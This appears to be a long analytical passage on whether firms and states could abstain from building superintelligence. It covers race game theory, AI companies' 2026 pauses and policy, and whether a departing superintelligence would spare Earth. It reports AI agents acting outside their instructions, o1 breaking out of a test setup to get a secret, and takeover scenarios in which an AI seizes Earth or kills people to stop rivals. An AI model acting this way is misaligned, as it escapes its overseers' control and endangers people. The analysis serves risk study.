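Tainter later described the Byzantine Empire as a state that saved itself by becoming simpler. In the seventh century it lost its richest provinces to Arab armies and could no longer afford its old army and administration. It cut soldiers' pay and supported many of them with land. Cities shrank, and fewer people could read. The empire lasted another 800 years and was rich and powerful again for part of that time. The emperors did not choose to lose the provinces, and historians disagree about how much of the simplification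 anyone planned.

Cambodia's rulers forced their people back to a less developed state. When the Khmer Rouge took power in 1975, they emptied the cities, abolished money and sent almost everyone to work on the land. Between 1.5 and 2 million people died before Vietnam's army overthrew the government in January 1979. The Khmer Rouge hoped to sell rice abroad and spend the money on industry, so even they did not want the country to stay agricultural permanently.

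Small communities such as the Amish have chosen restraint more freely and kept to it much longer, but they live inside a larger society that has not. In all these cases, people were escaping a problem, taking up something new or submitting to force. None involved a whole society that was secure and free to continue but preferred fewer abilities.

### Degrowth

Supporters of degrowth want rich countries to use less energy and fewer materials, deliberately and by democratic means, and to share what they have more equally. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, argues that this would also be the best protection against superintelligence.

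Pueyo, an ecologist, imagines that engineers have learned how to make a superintelligence pursue exactly the goals they want, and that governments leave markets alone. He asks which companies would prosper. A company grows mainly by reinvesting what remains after paying wages, investors, taxes and the cost of worn-out equipment. Companies that pay out less grow faster, so competition pushes all these payments down. Machines replace senior managers because the machines make better decisions, while clever advertising persuades the remaining workers to want more goods and work longer hours for them. Companies that pay no dividends outgrow those that do, so eventually the owners get nothing. The companies then sell mostly to each other and keep growing, though their growth no longer benefits anyone.

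Kulveit and colleagues later made a similar argument about economies that no longer need people, but Pueyo draws a hopeful conclusion from his. He argues that the rich have a selfish reason to support a different system, because they could not protect themselves from such an economy as they can from pollution and poverty. He suggests that customers, banks and governments could favour companies that paid good wages and used few resources, using a "common good balance sheet" that rates each company's social and environmental record. With less pressure to compete, companies would innovate more slowly, and people would have more time to decide how far to develop AI. Pueyo warns that this must happen before people depend too heavily on automated decisions to change course, and that point could come well before anyone builds a superintelligence.

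Pueyo removes almost every legal and technical limit from his imagined economy, so it is an extreme case, not a forecast. In real companies, shareholders can dismiss directors who never pay them. Pueyo would answer that the rest of the market outgrows such companies, but a government can protect them. He gives reasons why this would be difficult, but not why it would be impossible.

The bigger problem is getting countries to adopt degrowth. None has yet deliberately shrunk its economy over a period of decades. If companies that pursue growth beat those that do not, countries that pursue it probably do too, and a country that adopted degrowth alone would fall behind. Degrowth therefore needs much the same agreement among rivals as a ban on superintelligence, but it would affect housing, travel, food and nearly everything else people buy. It seems a harder way to stop superintelligence than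 a ban, unless people want degrowth for other reasons.

Degrowth would not be a return to an earlier stage of technology either, because a country can use fewer resources without losing technical knowledge. Britain uses over a quarter less energy than it did in 2005 and has a larger economy, though its energy use fell partly because it imports more goods, which other countries use energy to make.

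### Civilisations that stop growing

Growth in energy use has to stop eventually. People now use about 2 × 10¹³ watts. If this increased tenfold every century, or about 2.3% a year, it would equal the Sun's entire output in just over 1,300 years. In "The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox" (2009), Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum proposed that astronomers have found no other civilisations because such growth is unsustainable. Civilisations that tried to expand exponentially across the galaxy may have collapsed, and those that lasted may have grown slowly or not at all, which would make them hard to see.

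Michael Wong and Stuart Bartlett proposed a more detailed mechanism in 2022, based on research about cities. A city's total wages and output of inventions are roughly proportional to its population raised to the power of 1.15, so both increase by a factor of about 2.2 when the population doubles. If a whole civilisation grew in this way, its growth rate would rise as it got bigger, and mathematically it would become infinitely large in a finite time. With an exponent of 1.15 and an initial growth rate of 2% a year, that would take 1/(0.02 × 0.15), or about 330 years.

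A real civilisation would run short of something first, unless an important innovation let it start again with new resources. In Wong and Bartlett's account, each fresh start lasts less time than the one before, so the civilisation needs major innovations more and more often. Eventually the innovations can't come fast enough and it collapses, which they call "asymptotic burnout". A civilisation that saw this coming might choose stability over growth, which they call "homeostatic awakening".

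Extending the theory from cities to planets is a big step, because comparing large and small cities at one time does not show how a single society will develop over centuries. The growth rate of the world's population has also fallen by more than half since the 1960s, while the theory implies that it should have risen. People mostly had fewer children for private reasons, such as education, contraception and the cost of raising them, and not for the sake of the planet's stability, except perhaps in countries such as China that limited births by law. This weakens the optimistic reading that the slowdown is the beginning of an awakening.

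Vallstrom (2026), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, suggests that advanced civilisations stop expanding because they have enough. He cites evidence that people's well-being rises with the logarithm of their income. If the same is true of civilisations, going from one star to ten is worth as much as going from ten billion to a hundred billion, and at some point extra stars are not worth the effort of reaching them. The evidence comes from humans, though, and a machine whose goal was to make as many copies of something as possible would not have the same reason to stop.

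Vallstrom also expects old societies to give way to superintelligent AI, so the civilisations that hold back from expansion in his quiet galaxy might be superintelligences. A civilisation can limit its territory or energy use without limiting its intelligence, and humanity could reach superintelligence long before its energy use came near the Sun's output. Even if every lasting civilisation stops growing, it does not follow that any of them declined to build a superintelligence.

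The silence is weak evidence that civilisations stop, and it is also weak evidence for Smart's claim that they turn inward. Jason Wright and colleagues calculated in 2018 that radio astronomers had covered only a tiny fraction of what they could search, about the same as the volume of a hot tub compared with that of the world's oceans. Intelligent life may also be so rare that none is near enough for us to notice.

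Restraint would also have to be almost universal to explain the silence. If 1,000 civilisations had arisen and each independently had a 99% chance of limiting itself, the chance that all of them did would be about 0.004%. A physical barrier that stopped every civilisation could explain the silence without such restraint, but their failure to spread would then not be a choice, so it would not be evidence of whether intelligent beings are willing to hold back.

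### Whether abstaining would be a return

Local regress is common, but there is no known case of the whole world regressing lastingly or by choice. This doesn't prove that a global return is impossible, because the world has been a single connected society for only a few centuries and no one has seriously tried to turn all of it back. But anyone who proposes such a return has no example to learn from.

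Abstaining from superintelligence would be a halt rather than a return, since nobody has one to give up. A world that abstained could still learn to slow ageing or build homes in space, so it would not have to stay on a plateau. Bostrom thinks a plateau is unlikely partly because something would have to block every route to a fundamentally different human condition, including biotechnology and nanotechnology as well as AI. For people to stay on a plateau by choice, he says, enough of them must come to oppose further development, they must prevent every country and underground group from continuing it, and their successors must uphold the decision for tens of thousands of years or more. A worldwide ban on superintelligence for a few decades would still have to stop every country and underground group, but it would not have to be upheld for millennia.

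He adds that whatever enforced the decision must not itself transform human life, as worldwide surveillance or mind control might. Such a transformation would contradict the claim that the human condition could stay the same for ever. Heavy surveillance would also be a serious drawback for someone who only wants to prevent superintelligence, but the ban could still work.

A late halt would come closer to a return, because people might have to relearn programming or medical research after handing them over to AI. A superintelligence's departure could force a much bigger return on the people who stayed. If it had run their power grids, hospitals and laboratories for a generation, few people would have practised the skills needed to run them, and by Henrich's formula even a large country could have too few learners to maintain the harder ones. Similarly, British potters did without the wheel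 for almost three hundred years after the army's money stopped. Owners who planned to let a superintelligence go would need to train people to replace it while it was still better at the work than they were, and somebody would have to pay for that training.

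## Whether rival firms and states can hold back together

Holding back from superintelligence would require every capable developer to stop, but each might fear that a rival would carry on. Researchers have studied this problem with simple mathematical games. In 2026 AI companies began to pause and delay some of their own work, so we can now compare these games with what real rivals did.

### How a race wears away caution

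In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. If the winner chose 0.7, for example, there is a 30% chance of disaster.

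A team gets 1 point if its own AI succeeds and 0 after any disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the other teams. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *µ*. Dropping every precaution adds only 1 to a team's score in the race, so skill matters more than recklessness when *µ* is large.

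Suppose there are *n* teams and none of them knows how capable any team is, including itself. Let *s* be a team's level of safety, *e* the enmity between teams, and *µ* how much skill matters. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/*µ*. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *se* to it, so it gains ε*se*/*µ*. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases the lower safety reduces its payoff by ε, so its expected loss is ε/*n*. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = *µ*/(*en*), and no team can then do better by changing only its own safety. The chance of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least *en*. It rises with more teams or more enmity, and falls if skill matters more.

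The paper's other formulas cover teams that know their own capability or every team's. With *µ* = 2, they give these chances of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous because teams can see when recklessness would help them win. A team that knows it is weak has to take risks to have a chance. If everyone's capability is public, the leader cuts its precautions just far enough to stay ahead of the team in second place, so close races are the most dangerous. Adding teams sometimes lowers the risk. When skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, a weak team that took risks is less likely to win a larger race.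 At *µ* = 4 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge and building trust between them. But every team in their model has to race and can choose only how carefully. We can therefore use the model to explain why a race would be dangerous, but not to work out whether the racers could call it off.

### When holding back pays

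For that we need a game in which firms can stop. Suppose two firms each choose to hold back or to race. The invented numbers below show what one firm expects to get from each outcome, and they vary with how likely a firm that races alone is to lose control of its machine.

| The firm | Its rival | No risk | 10% risk | 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Races | Holds back | 4 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
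| Holds back | Races | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Races | Races | 1 | −0.65 | −2.3 |

Without any risk, a firm gets one point more by racing than by holding back, whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) applies the term to the AI companies. A promise to hold back doesn't solve the problem, because each firm gains by breaking it.

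Verification can remove the incentive to cheat. Suppose that a firm goes back to racing when it catches its rival cheating, which leaves the cheat with 1 instead of 4. If the chance of catching the cheat in time is *d*, the cheat can expect 4 − 3*d*. This is less than the 3 it would get if both firms held back, as long as *d* is above a third. Inspectors could therefore miss some violations, provided they caught enough of them before the cheat had won.

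In the other columns, both firms lose 10 points if control is lost. When both race, they cut corners, which raises the risk by half, from 10% to 15% or from 20% to 30%. At 10%, a firm does better to hold back if its rival does, scoring 3 instead of 2.6, but it does better to race if its rival races. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. At 20%, holding back is the better choice whatever the rival does, and even a firm that was sure to win the race would prefer mutual restraint. With these payoffs, the firms always race if the risk is below about 7% and always hold back if it is above about 15%.

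A firm that wrongly puts the risk at 2% will still race, even if the real figure is 20%.

More elaborate models have the same three ranges. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which a reckless player may lose everything. If both players must be either always careful or always reckless, only recklessness is stable when the chance of losing everything is below about 52%, and only caution is stable when it is above 92%. In between, either can last. The upper limit is so high because a careful player who meets a reckless one gets only 5.4 points, while two reckless players get 68 each if nothing goes wrong. Even with a 90% chance of losing everything, two reckless players average 6.8 points each, which is more than either would get by switching to caution alone.

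*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than a firm at full speed. Whenever the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety research, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits, and this risk doesn't fall as the gap widens. Suppose profits would grow by 10% a year if both firms raced, and safety research moves at half their top speed. If both slowed to that pace, their profits would grow by 5% a year with no risk of disaster. Both would then be worse off racing if the risk of disaster from doing so were above about 5% a year.

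A shared interest in slowing down isn't always enough, because one firm might still want to get ahead of the other. Fudenberg and Koh find that only racing is stable when the risk is low, only pacing (holding back) is stable when the risk is high, and either can be stable in between. Faster safety research and more patient firms favour pacing. The firms in the model care only about profit, so real firms that also cared about everyone else would find it easier to hold back.

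Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing becomes harder when firms can hide their latest work for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Ignorance is safest in *Racing to the Precipice*, but the teams in that model choose once and cannot respond to a rival that slows down. Firms that can respond need to see what the others are doing.

Governments may be harder to restrain than firms because they fear defeat as well as lost income. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. It adds that a race would take time and money away from safety research, encourage secrecy and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing also makes a country's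 opponents more likely to race. If so, a government that treats its rival's racing as fixed when choosing its best response overlooks its own influence on the rival.

### Anthropic's change of policy

In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, committed to stop developing and releasing models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026. According to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, those others would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

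A firm reasons this way when it expects its rivals to race. Under the new policy, Anthropic promises to delay in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors. If it has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have a comparable model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its leading competitors can make such a case, it will delay until it is at least as safe as they are.

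Holding back when others do is a sensible strategy in the middle range of the game, where either outcome can last. But Anthropic's policy does not commit it to delay when the race is close and a rival is careless, which is when precautions erode fastest, by the logic of *Racing to the Precipice*. Anthropic also judges for itself whether the policy's conditions are met, and expects to often lack the information to tell.

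Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons in its announcement. Its models passed most of the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but the tests were not enough to prove them dangerous. A company with such ambiguous evidence has trouble persuading competitors or governments to act. Anthropic also complained of an "anti-regulatory political climate" and thought some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for a single company. Semafor quotes an executive who saw no sense in making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

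Anthropic's decision to give up its unconditional promise to stop is strong evidence for the sceptic. The company had made caution part of its identity, and it dropped the promise before the situation it feared had arisen.

### The pauses of 2026

Later that year, on 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. It does not call for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. The signatories wrote that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Axios reported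 that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording.

A letter like this commits a company to very little, since it asks only for tools that someone might use later. It may still matter if either outcome is stable, because each firm then has to guess what the others want. An engineer at one company now knows that hundreds of engineers at its competitors are worried too.

The companies also stopped some of their own work. OpenAI described its August pauses in a September post, *Path to Astra*, and Anthropic announced its own on 31 August. The Associated Press reported OpenAI's September pause, and Reuters reported the shelved release. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* covers Anthropic's delay in November.

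| Announced | Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks |
| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August |
| August | Anthropic | Riskier kinds of training | Several weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Other training and tool use by its most capable models | Until it was confident in new safeguards |
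| September | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |
| November | Anthropic | Initial training of its next model | At least six weeks |

Most of these decisions followed security breaches in which AI agents acted outside their instructions, or tests in which a model did not reliably stay within its limits. Altman said one breach had forced OpenAI to pause training. A company has selfish reasons to stop and repair a system that is attacking other people's computers, so these pauses are weak evidence of whether it would give up an advantage for the common good.

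Anthropic's November delay is a better test. The company postponed initial training from November to January to improve security and make the model's behaviour safer, and said no incident had prompted the delay. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary, Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it was better at detecting misuse. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic was three months ahead, a six-week delay put half its lead at risk.

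None of this amounts to abstaining. By November OpenAI had a successor to GPT-6 Astra, and Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* observes that Anthropic and its competitors had kept announcing more powerful models since Amodei first called for a slowdown. But two leading developers did pause, one of them without an accident forcing it to, which refutes the claim that no leading developer will ever stop. The weaker claim that no developer will stop for long while its rivals carry on has not been refuted.

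It is less clear whether restraint spreads. When Anthropic promised in September to let independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access, Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Six researchers from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had been working inside Anthropic since mid-October. But letting in evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than losing six weeks. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that is behind keeps racing even when the leader waits, but the two can still hold back once they are level. Google says the last of its four models ranked first on an index of coding agents, however, so Google may have been doing more than catching up.

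Elon Musk, who also endorsed the idea of pacing, said that research itself was unlikely to slow down but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. This would reduce misuse, but it would also make it harder for companies to see what their rivals have, which would make pacing harder to sustain. Evaluators inside every company could reduce this problem if they could tell the other companies enough to reassure them.

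### Slowing down without stopping

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He thinks today's models are worth studying, and that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible.

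In November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His reasons were that authoritarian states must not get there first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that he believes people can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. So he accepts most of the sceptic's case against abstaining, but he denies that competition must also set the pace. He thinks competition can even encourage caution. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become much more interested in the practice. In the terms of *Racing to the Precipice*, a team would then lose less of its score by taking precautions.

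Amodei's most specific proposal is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Anthropic has adopted a rule barring a new model that advances the frontier from helping with research on future models for 14 days, except safety research. He wants a law that sets the wait at 60 to 90 days.

A wait of this kind has little effect on slow development but greatly slows a fast loop. Suppose each model does all the research for the next one, and the research takes 120 days. There would be about three generations a year without a wait, 2.7 with a 14-day wait and 1.7 with a 90-day wait. If the research took only 10 days, there would be about 36 generations a year without a wait, 15 with a 14-day wait and fewer than four with a 90-day wait. The real slowdown would be smaller, because older models could keep working during the wait.

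Some critics think the proposals would mainly protect the companies that are already ahead. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected that only frontier companies can afford the lawyers, so they would write the rules and shut others out. He also asked who would oversee the officials in charge. Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November, so it has a lot to gain from a good reputation and weaker competition. These are serious objections for anyone who has to buy AI from the remaining companies. But shutting companies out could make a race less dangerous, since having fewer teams usually makes the race safer in *Racing to the Precipice*.

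American competition law is a more immediate obstacle. An agreement among competitors to develop their products more slowly could look like a cartel. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that fear of prosecution or scrutiny may deter companies from working together even when the public would clearly benefit. He explores how the government could allow cooperation on safety without giving up the main principles of competition policy. Amodei says that some of the most useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" without government support. Devor reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet ‘swarm’ threat* that Altman told his staff that OpenAI was open to slowing down but that he worried competitors would not want to coordinate. A government could deal with both the legal risk and competitors' reluctance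 by setting the same rules for everyone.

### Washington and Beijing

The US government has already held models back. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials had forced a delay in the full release of an OpenAI model. These measures applied to particular models that the government thought dangerous, but they are strong evidence that a government can stop a leading company.

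President Trump nevertheless rejected a general slowdown. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes his reason as "whoever wins AI wins". This reasoning fits the no-risk column of the table above, in which racing is always better. A president who believed that even the winner might lose control would face different payoffs. Amodei and Altman are among the people best placed to tell him about that risk, but their companies have kept building the machines, which may make their warnings less convincing.

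On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it relies on the companies to police themselves, with internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Amodei says it recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Nobody can enforce it in court, so it doesn't change what a company gains by racing. It might still raise the chance that others notice a company racing, if the auditors are independent and can publish their findings.

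China's reaction was hostile too. According to Alberto, the state-run *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. The accusation had some basis, because Amodei wants the United States to cooperate with China on safety while still restricting Chinese access to advanced chips. The restrictions help preserve the American lead, which he thinks is rarely more than six to 12 months, and that lead gives American companies some room to slow down. But the restrictions also increase what *Racing to the Precipice* calls enmity and give China a reason to treat any proposal for a joint slowdown as a trick.

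The American and Chinese governments have nevertheless made a small start. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and Reuters reported that the two countries had also agreed to hold talks about AI. A hotline can stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but the two sides would need inspections of the kind the draft treaties describe to confirm that neither is still training a dangerous model.

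### What the public wants

Most people seem to favour more restraint than their governments do. Petitions such as the *Statement on Superintelligence* attract people who already agree with them, so polls are better evidence.

In January 2025 the polling company YouGov asked 2,344 British adults about AI on behalf of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban. Sixty per cent supported outlawing the development of "smarter-than-human" AI, and 87% supported a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before releasing them. In the autumn of 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which also wants a ban, surveyed 2,000 American adults. Sixty-four per cent thought nobody should develop superhuman AI, either ever or until it was proven safe and controllable. Only 5% favoured fast development without regulation.

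Campaigners with an interest in the answers paid for both polls. The American figure of 64% also combines people who want superhuman AI once it is safe with people who never want it, so it measures support for waiting, not for a permanent ban. But a poll by a more neutral company points the same way. In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that wants the United States to stay ahead in AI, asked 3,128 American adults to choose between two policies. Eighty per cent preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while about one in ten preferred to develop AI as fast as possible, even with fewer rules.

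The Gallup question mentions a drawback, which makes the answers more informative, but none of the three polls measured how many people would accept a ban if China went ahead. All three also came before the breaches of 2026, which may have changed people's minds in either direction or made them care more.

Opinion of this kind has had little effect on federal policy so far. One likely reason is that people can agree with a statement about AI without letting it decide their vote. In 2025 few Americans named AI as the country's most important problem, so politicians could ignore the majority at little risk. Many voters also have pensions or other savings that a slowdown could shrink, which may make them less keen on strict rules. Axios estimates that about 40% of the stock market depends on expectations about AI, and that shares make up a record third of Americans' wealth.

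Legislation is also slow. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares it to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. In four years, the length of one presidential term, AI models went from barely writing a line of working code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

At the end of 2026, a Democratic majority was due to take over Congress the following January, and Representative Greg Casar renewed his call for a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control" on the day Amodei published his second essay. According to Punto Informatico, the new Congress could make a law on AI development more likely. But Trump can veto such a law, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers, so supporters of a ban would need many Republicans or a different president.

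## Whether a departing superintelligence would leave Earth habitable

If a superintelligence would fly away and leave people alone, a collective failure to hold back from building one would matter much less. People could go on living on Earth only if the machine did not wreck the planet on its way out or come back for it later. Those who expect it to leave people alone usually point to the size of space. The galaxy has at least a hundred billion stars, so a machine that could reach them would seem to have little to gain from one small inhabited planet. But the reasons Moravec and de Garis gave for machines to leave are not reasons to spare Earth.

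### What Earth's sunlight is worth

At Earth's distance from the Sun, *d*, sunlight is spread over a sphere with an area of 4π*d*². Earth, with radius *r*, blocks a disc with an area of π*r*², so it receives *r*²/(4*d*²) of the light. With *r* at 6.4 × 10⁶ metres and *d* at 1.5 × 10¹¹ metres, that share is about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one part in 2.2 billion.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accepts this figure but argues that effective accelerationists are wrong to find it reassuring. He imagines machines building a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of collectors that captures nearly all the Sun's light. To keep Earth lit, they would have to leave a gap and give up 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of that light. The same share of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77.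 Yudkowsky's point is that Arnault won't necessarily give a stranger $77 just because he can easily afford it, and the machines likewise might not spare Earth its sunlight.

Keeping people alive would take few resources, but that matters only if a superintelligence wants them to live. It wouldn't need a large solar system to support them. Eight billion human bodies use about 100 watts each, or 800 billion watts in total, which is about five millionths of the sunlight that falls on Earth.

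### Trading and taking

Comparative advantage is a well-known economic reason to expect the strong to trade with the weak. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs six hours to make ten hot dogs and four hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs ten hours for each of these jobs. Both countries want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia needs 26 hours of work and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia swaps 30 buns for 15 Sylvanian hot dogs, it needs 25 hours and Sylvania 45. Both countries save time, even though Freedonia makes both goods faster.

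The example compares trading with not trading and omits the possibility that Freedonia takes Sylvania's land. Suppose people can use a field's sunlight to make goods worth 1 to a machine, while the machine could use it to make goods worth 1,000. If the machine has to respect property, it may well buy what people make. If it can seize the field for less than 999, it gains more by doing that. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work was often worth less than their hay, and their numbers fell sharply.

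People could still bargain if a machine would lose a lot by fighting them. If it cared only about resources, it would offer them at most what it would lose in a fight, and that amount would shrink as the machine grew stronger. People also need a good deal of Earth, even though Earth is tiny compared with the galaxy. Even at the population density of Bangladesh, they would fill about 4% of the world's land. Leaving them that much might be a real sacrifice for a machine still building its first factories here.

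### Heat

A superintelligence could make Earth uninhabitable without meaning to, because nearly all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, modelled planets like Earth whose inhabitants use more energy every year. If energy use grows by about 1% a year, such a planet may become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years, whether the energy comes from its star, nuclear power or fossil fuels.

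Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, around 6,000 times as much power as people use. If industry released extra heat equal to a tenth of that sunlight, the planet would warm by roughly 7 °C, before counting the further warming from melting ice and extra water vapour. Starting from today's energy use, an industry that grew by 1% a year would release that much heat in about 640 years. Industry run by machines might grow much faster, and if it doubled every year, it would reach the same level in a little over nine years.

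Building in space would avoid much of this heat, but a Dyson sphere could also overheat Earth. A shell inside Earth's orbit has to radiate away the energy it captures, and if it did so evenly in all directions, Earth would receive about as much energy in infrared as it now receives in sunlight. If the shell also had a gap that let the usual sunlight through, the total would nearly double. Earth would then warm by about 50 °C, by the same fourth-power rule that governs a machine's cooling in space. To keep Earth habitable, the builders would therefore have to steer their waste heat away from it as well as leave a gap for sunlight.

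Peters (2025) found in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* that a sphere of solar panels around the Sun could work efficiently and let life on Earth survive only if it reached beyond Earth's orbit. Even then it would warm Earth, and a large sphere would raise the temperature by 140 °C, according to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*. But Peters also describes a partial sphere, at about twice Earth's distance from the Sun, that would generate electricity equal to 4% of the Sun's output and warm Earth by less than 3 °C.

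Machines could therefore have hundreds of billions of times as much power as people use now and still leave Earth habitable, if they planned for it and took no more. The partial sphere would need 1.3 × 10²³ kg of silicon, over 50 times the mass of the asteroid belt. The builders would have to take apart a planet to get it, and both Venus and Earth have enough.

### Taking both

Machines can also take both Earth and space, as Nate Soares, the president of Yudkowsky's institute, points out in *But why would the AI kill us?*. He argues that an indifferent machine's decision would depend only on whether harvesting Earth yielded more than it used. He recalls, without having checked the figure recently, that burning the living matter on a square metre of land releases about ten times as much energy as the sunlight that falls there in a day. That is a small amount, but still a net gain if collecting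 it takes less energy.

People have treated chimpanzees in much the same way. Humans have plenty of land elsewhere, and many want to protect chimpanzees, but both chimpanzee species are endangered because other people want the forest they live in.

Soares's second reason for a machine not to leave people alone is that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might compete with the first. He thinks killing people would be easier for the machine than watching them forever. The danger of a rival would be especially serious for a machine that left Earth, because it would be moving away from the only place known to produce rivals.

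In the discussion that followed, a commenter replied that several superintelligent guards for every person would use little energy compared with people's own bodies. If so, the machine would have a reason to control people but not necessarily to kill them. It would also not have fully left, since its guards would serve as Tegmark's gatekeeper. People could give it less reason to guard them by keeping a ban on superintelligence that it could check from a distance.

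### One aim without a limit

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a machine would want so little that it had no use for the whole Sun. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a machine with many wants would never be fully satisfied if even one of them had no limit. A diver who runs short of oxygen stops thinking about it once there is enough, but if the diver also wants to make the world better, there is always more to do.

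Even a modest aim can absorb endless resources. A machine whose only aim was to paint one car red could keep checking that it was red, or build defences in case aliens arrived in a million years to paint it blue. The more aims a machine has, the more likely it is that at least one is unlimited. With 100 aims, each with an independent 2% chance of being unlimited, that likelihood would be 87%.

Yudkowsky adds that a lazy machine might build an energetic one because that could be the easiest way to get its work done. He also expects companies to train laziness out of their systems, because persistent systems solve harder problems. His example is a security test of o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. The program that o1 was supposed to break into failed to start, so o1 found another way into the test equipment, started a new copy of the program and had it print the secret text. This is good evidence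 that training can produce persistence, but o1's goal had a clear end.

An aim without a limit also doesn't have to be a strong reason to take more. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, describes a machine whose satisfaction from wealth *w*, in dollars, is

1 − e^(−0.01*w*)

This machine always prefers more money, but its first $394 gives it 98% of all the satisfaction it could have. It would therefore choose a 51% chance of $394 over a 50% chance of ruling the universe. Once it owned an asteroid, taking Earth would add almost nothing to its satisfaction. Even a slight risk in taking Earth, or a weak preference against hurting anyone, would outweigh the gain.

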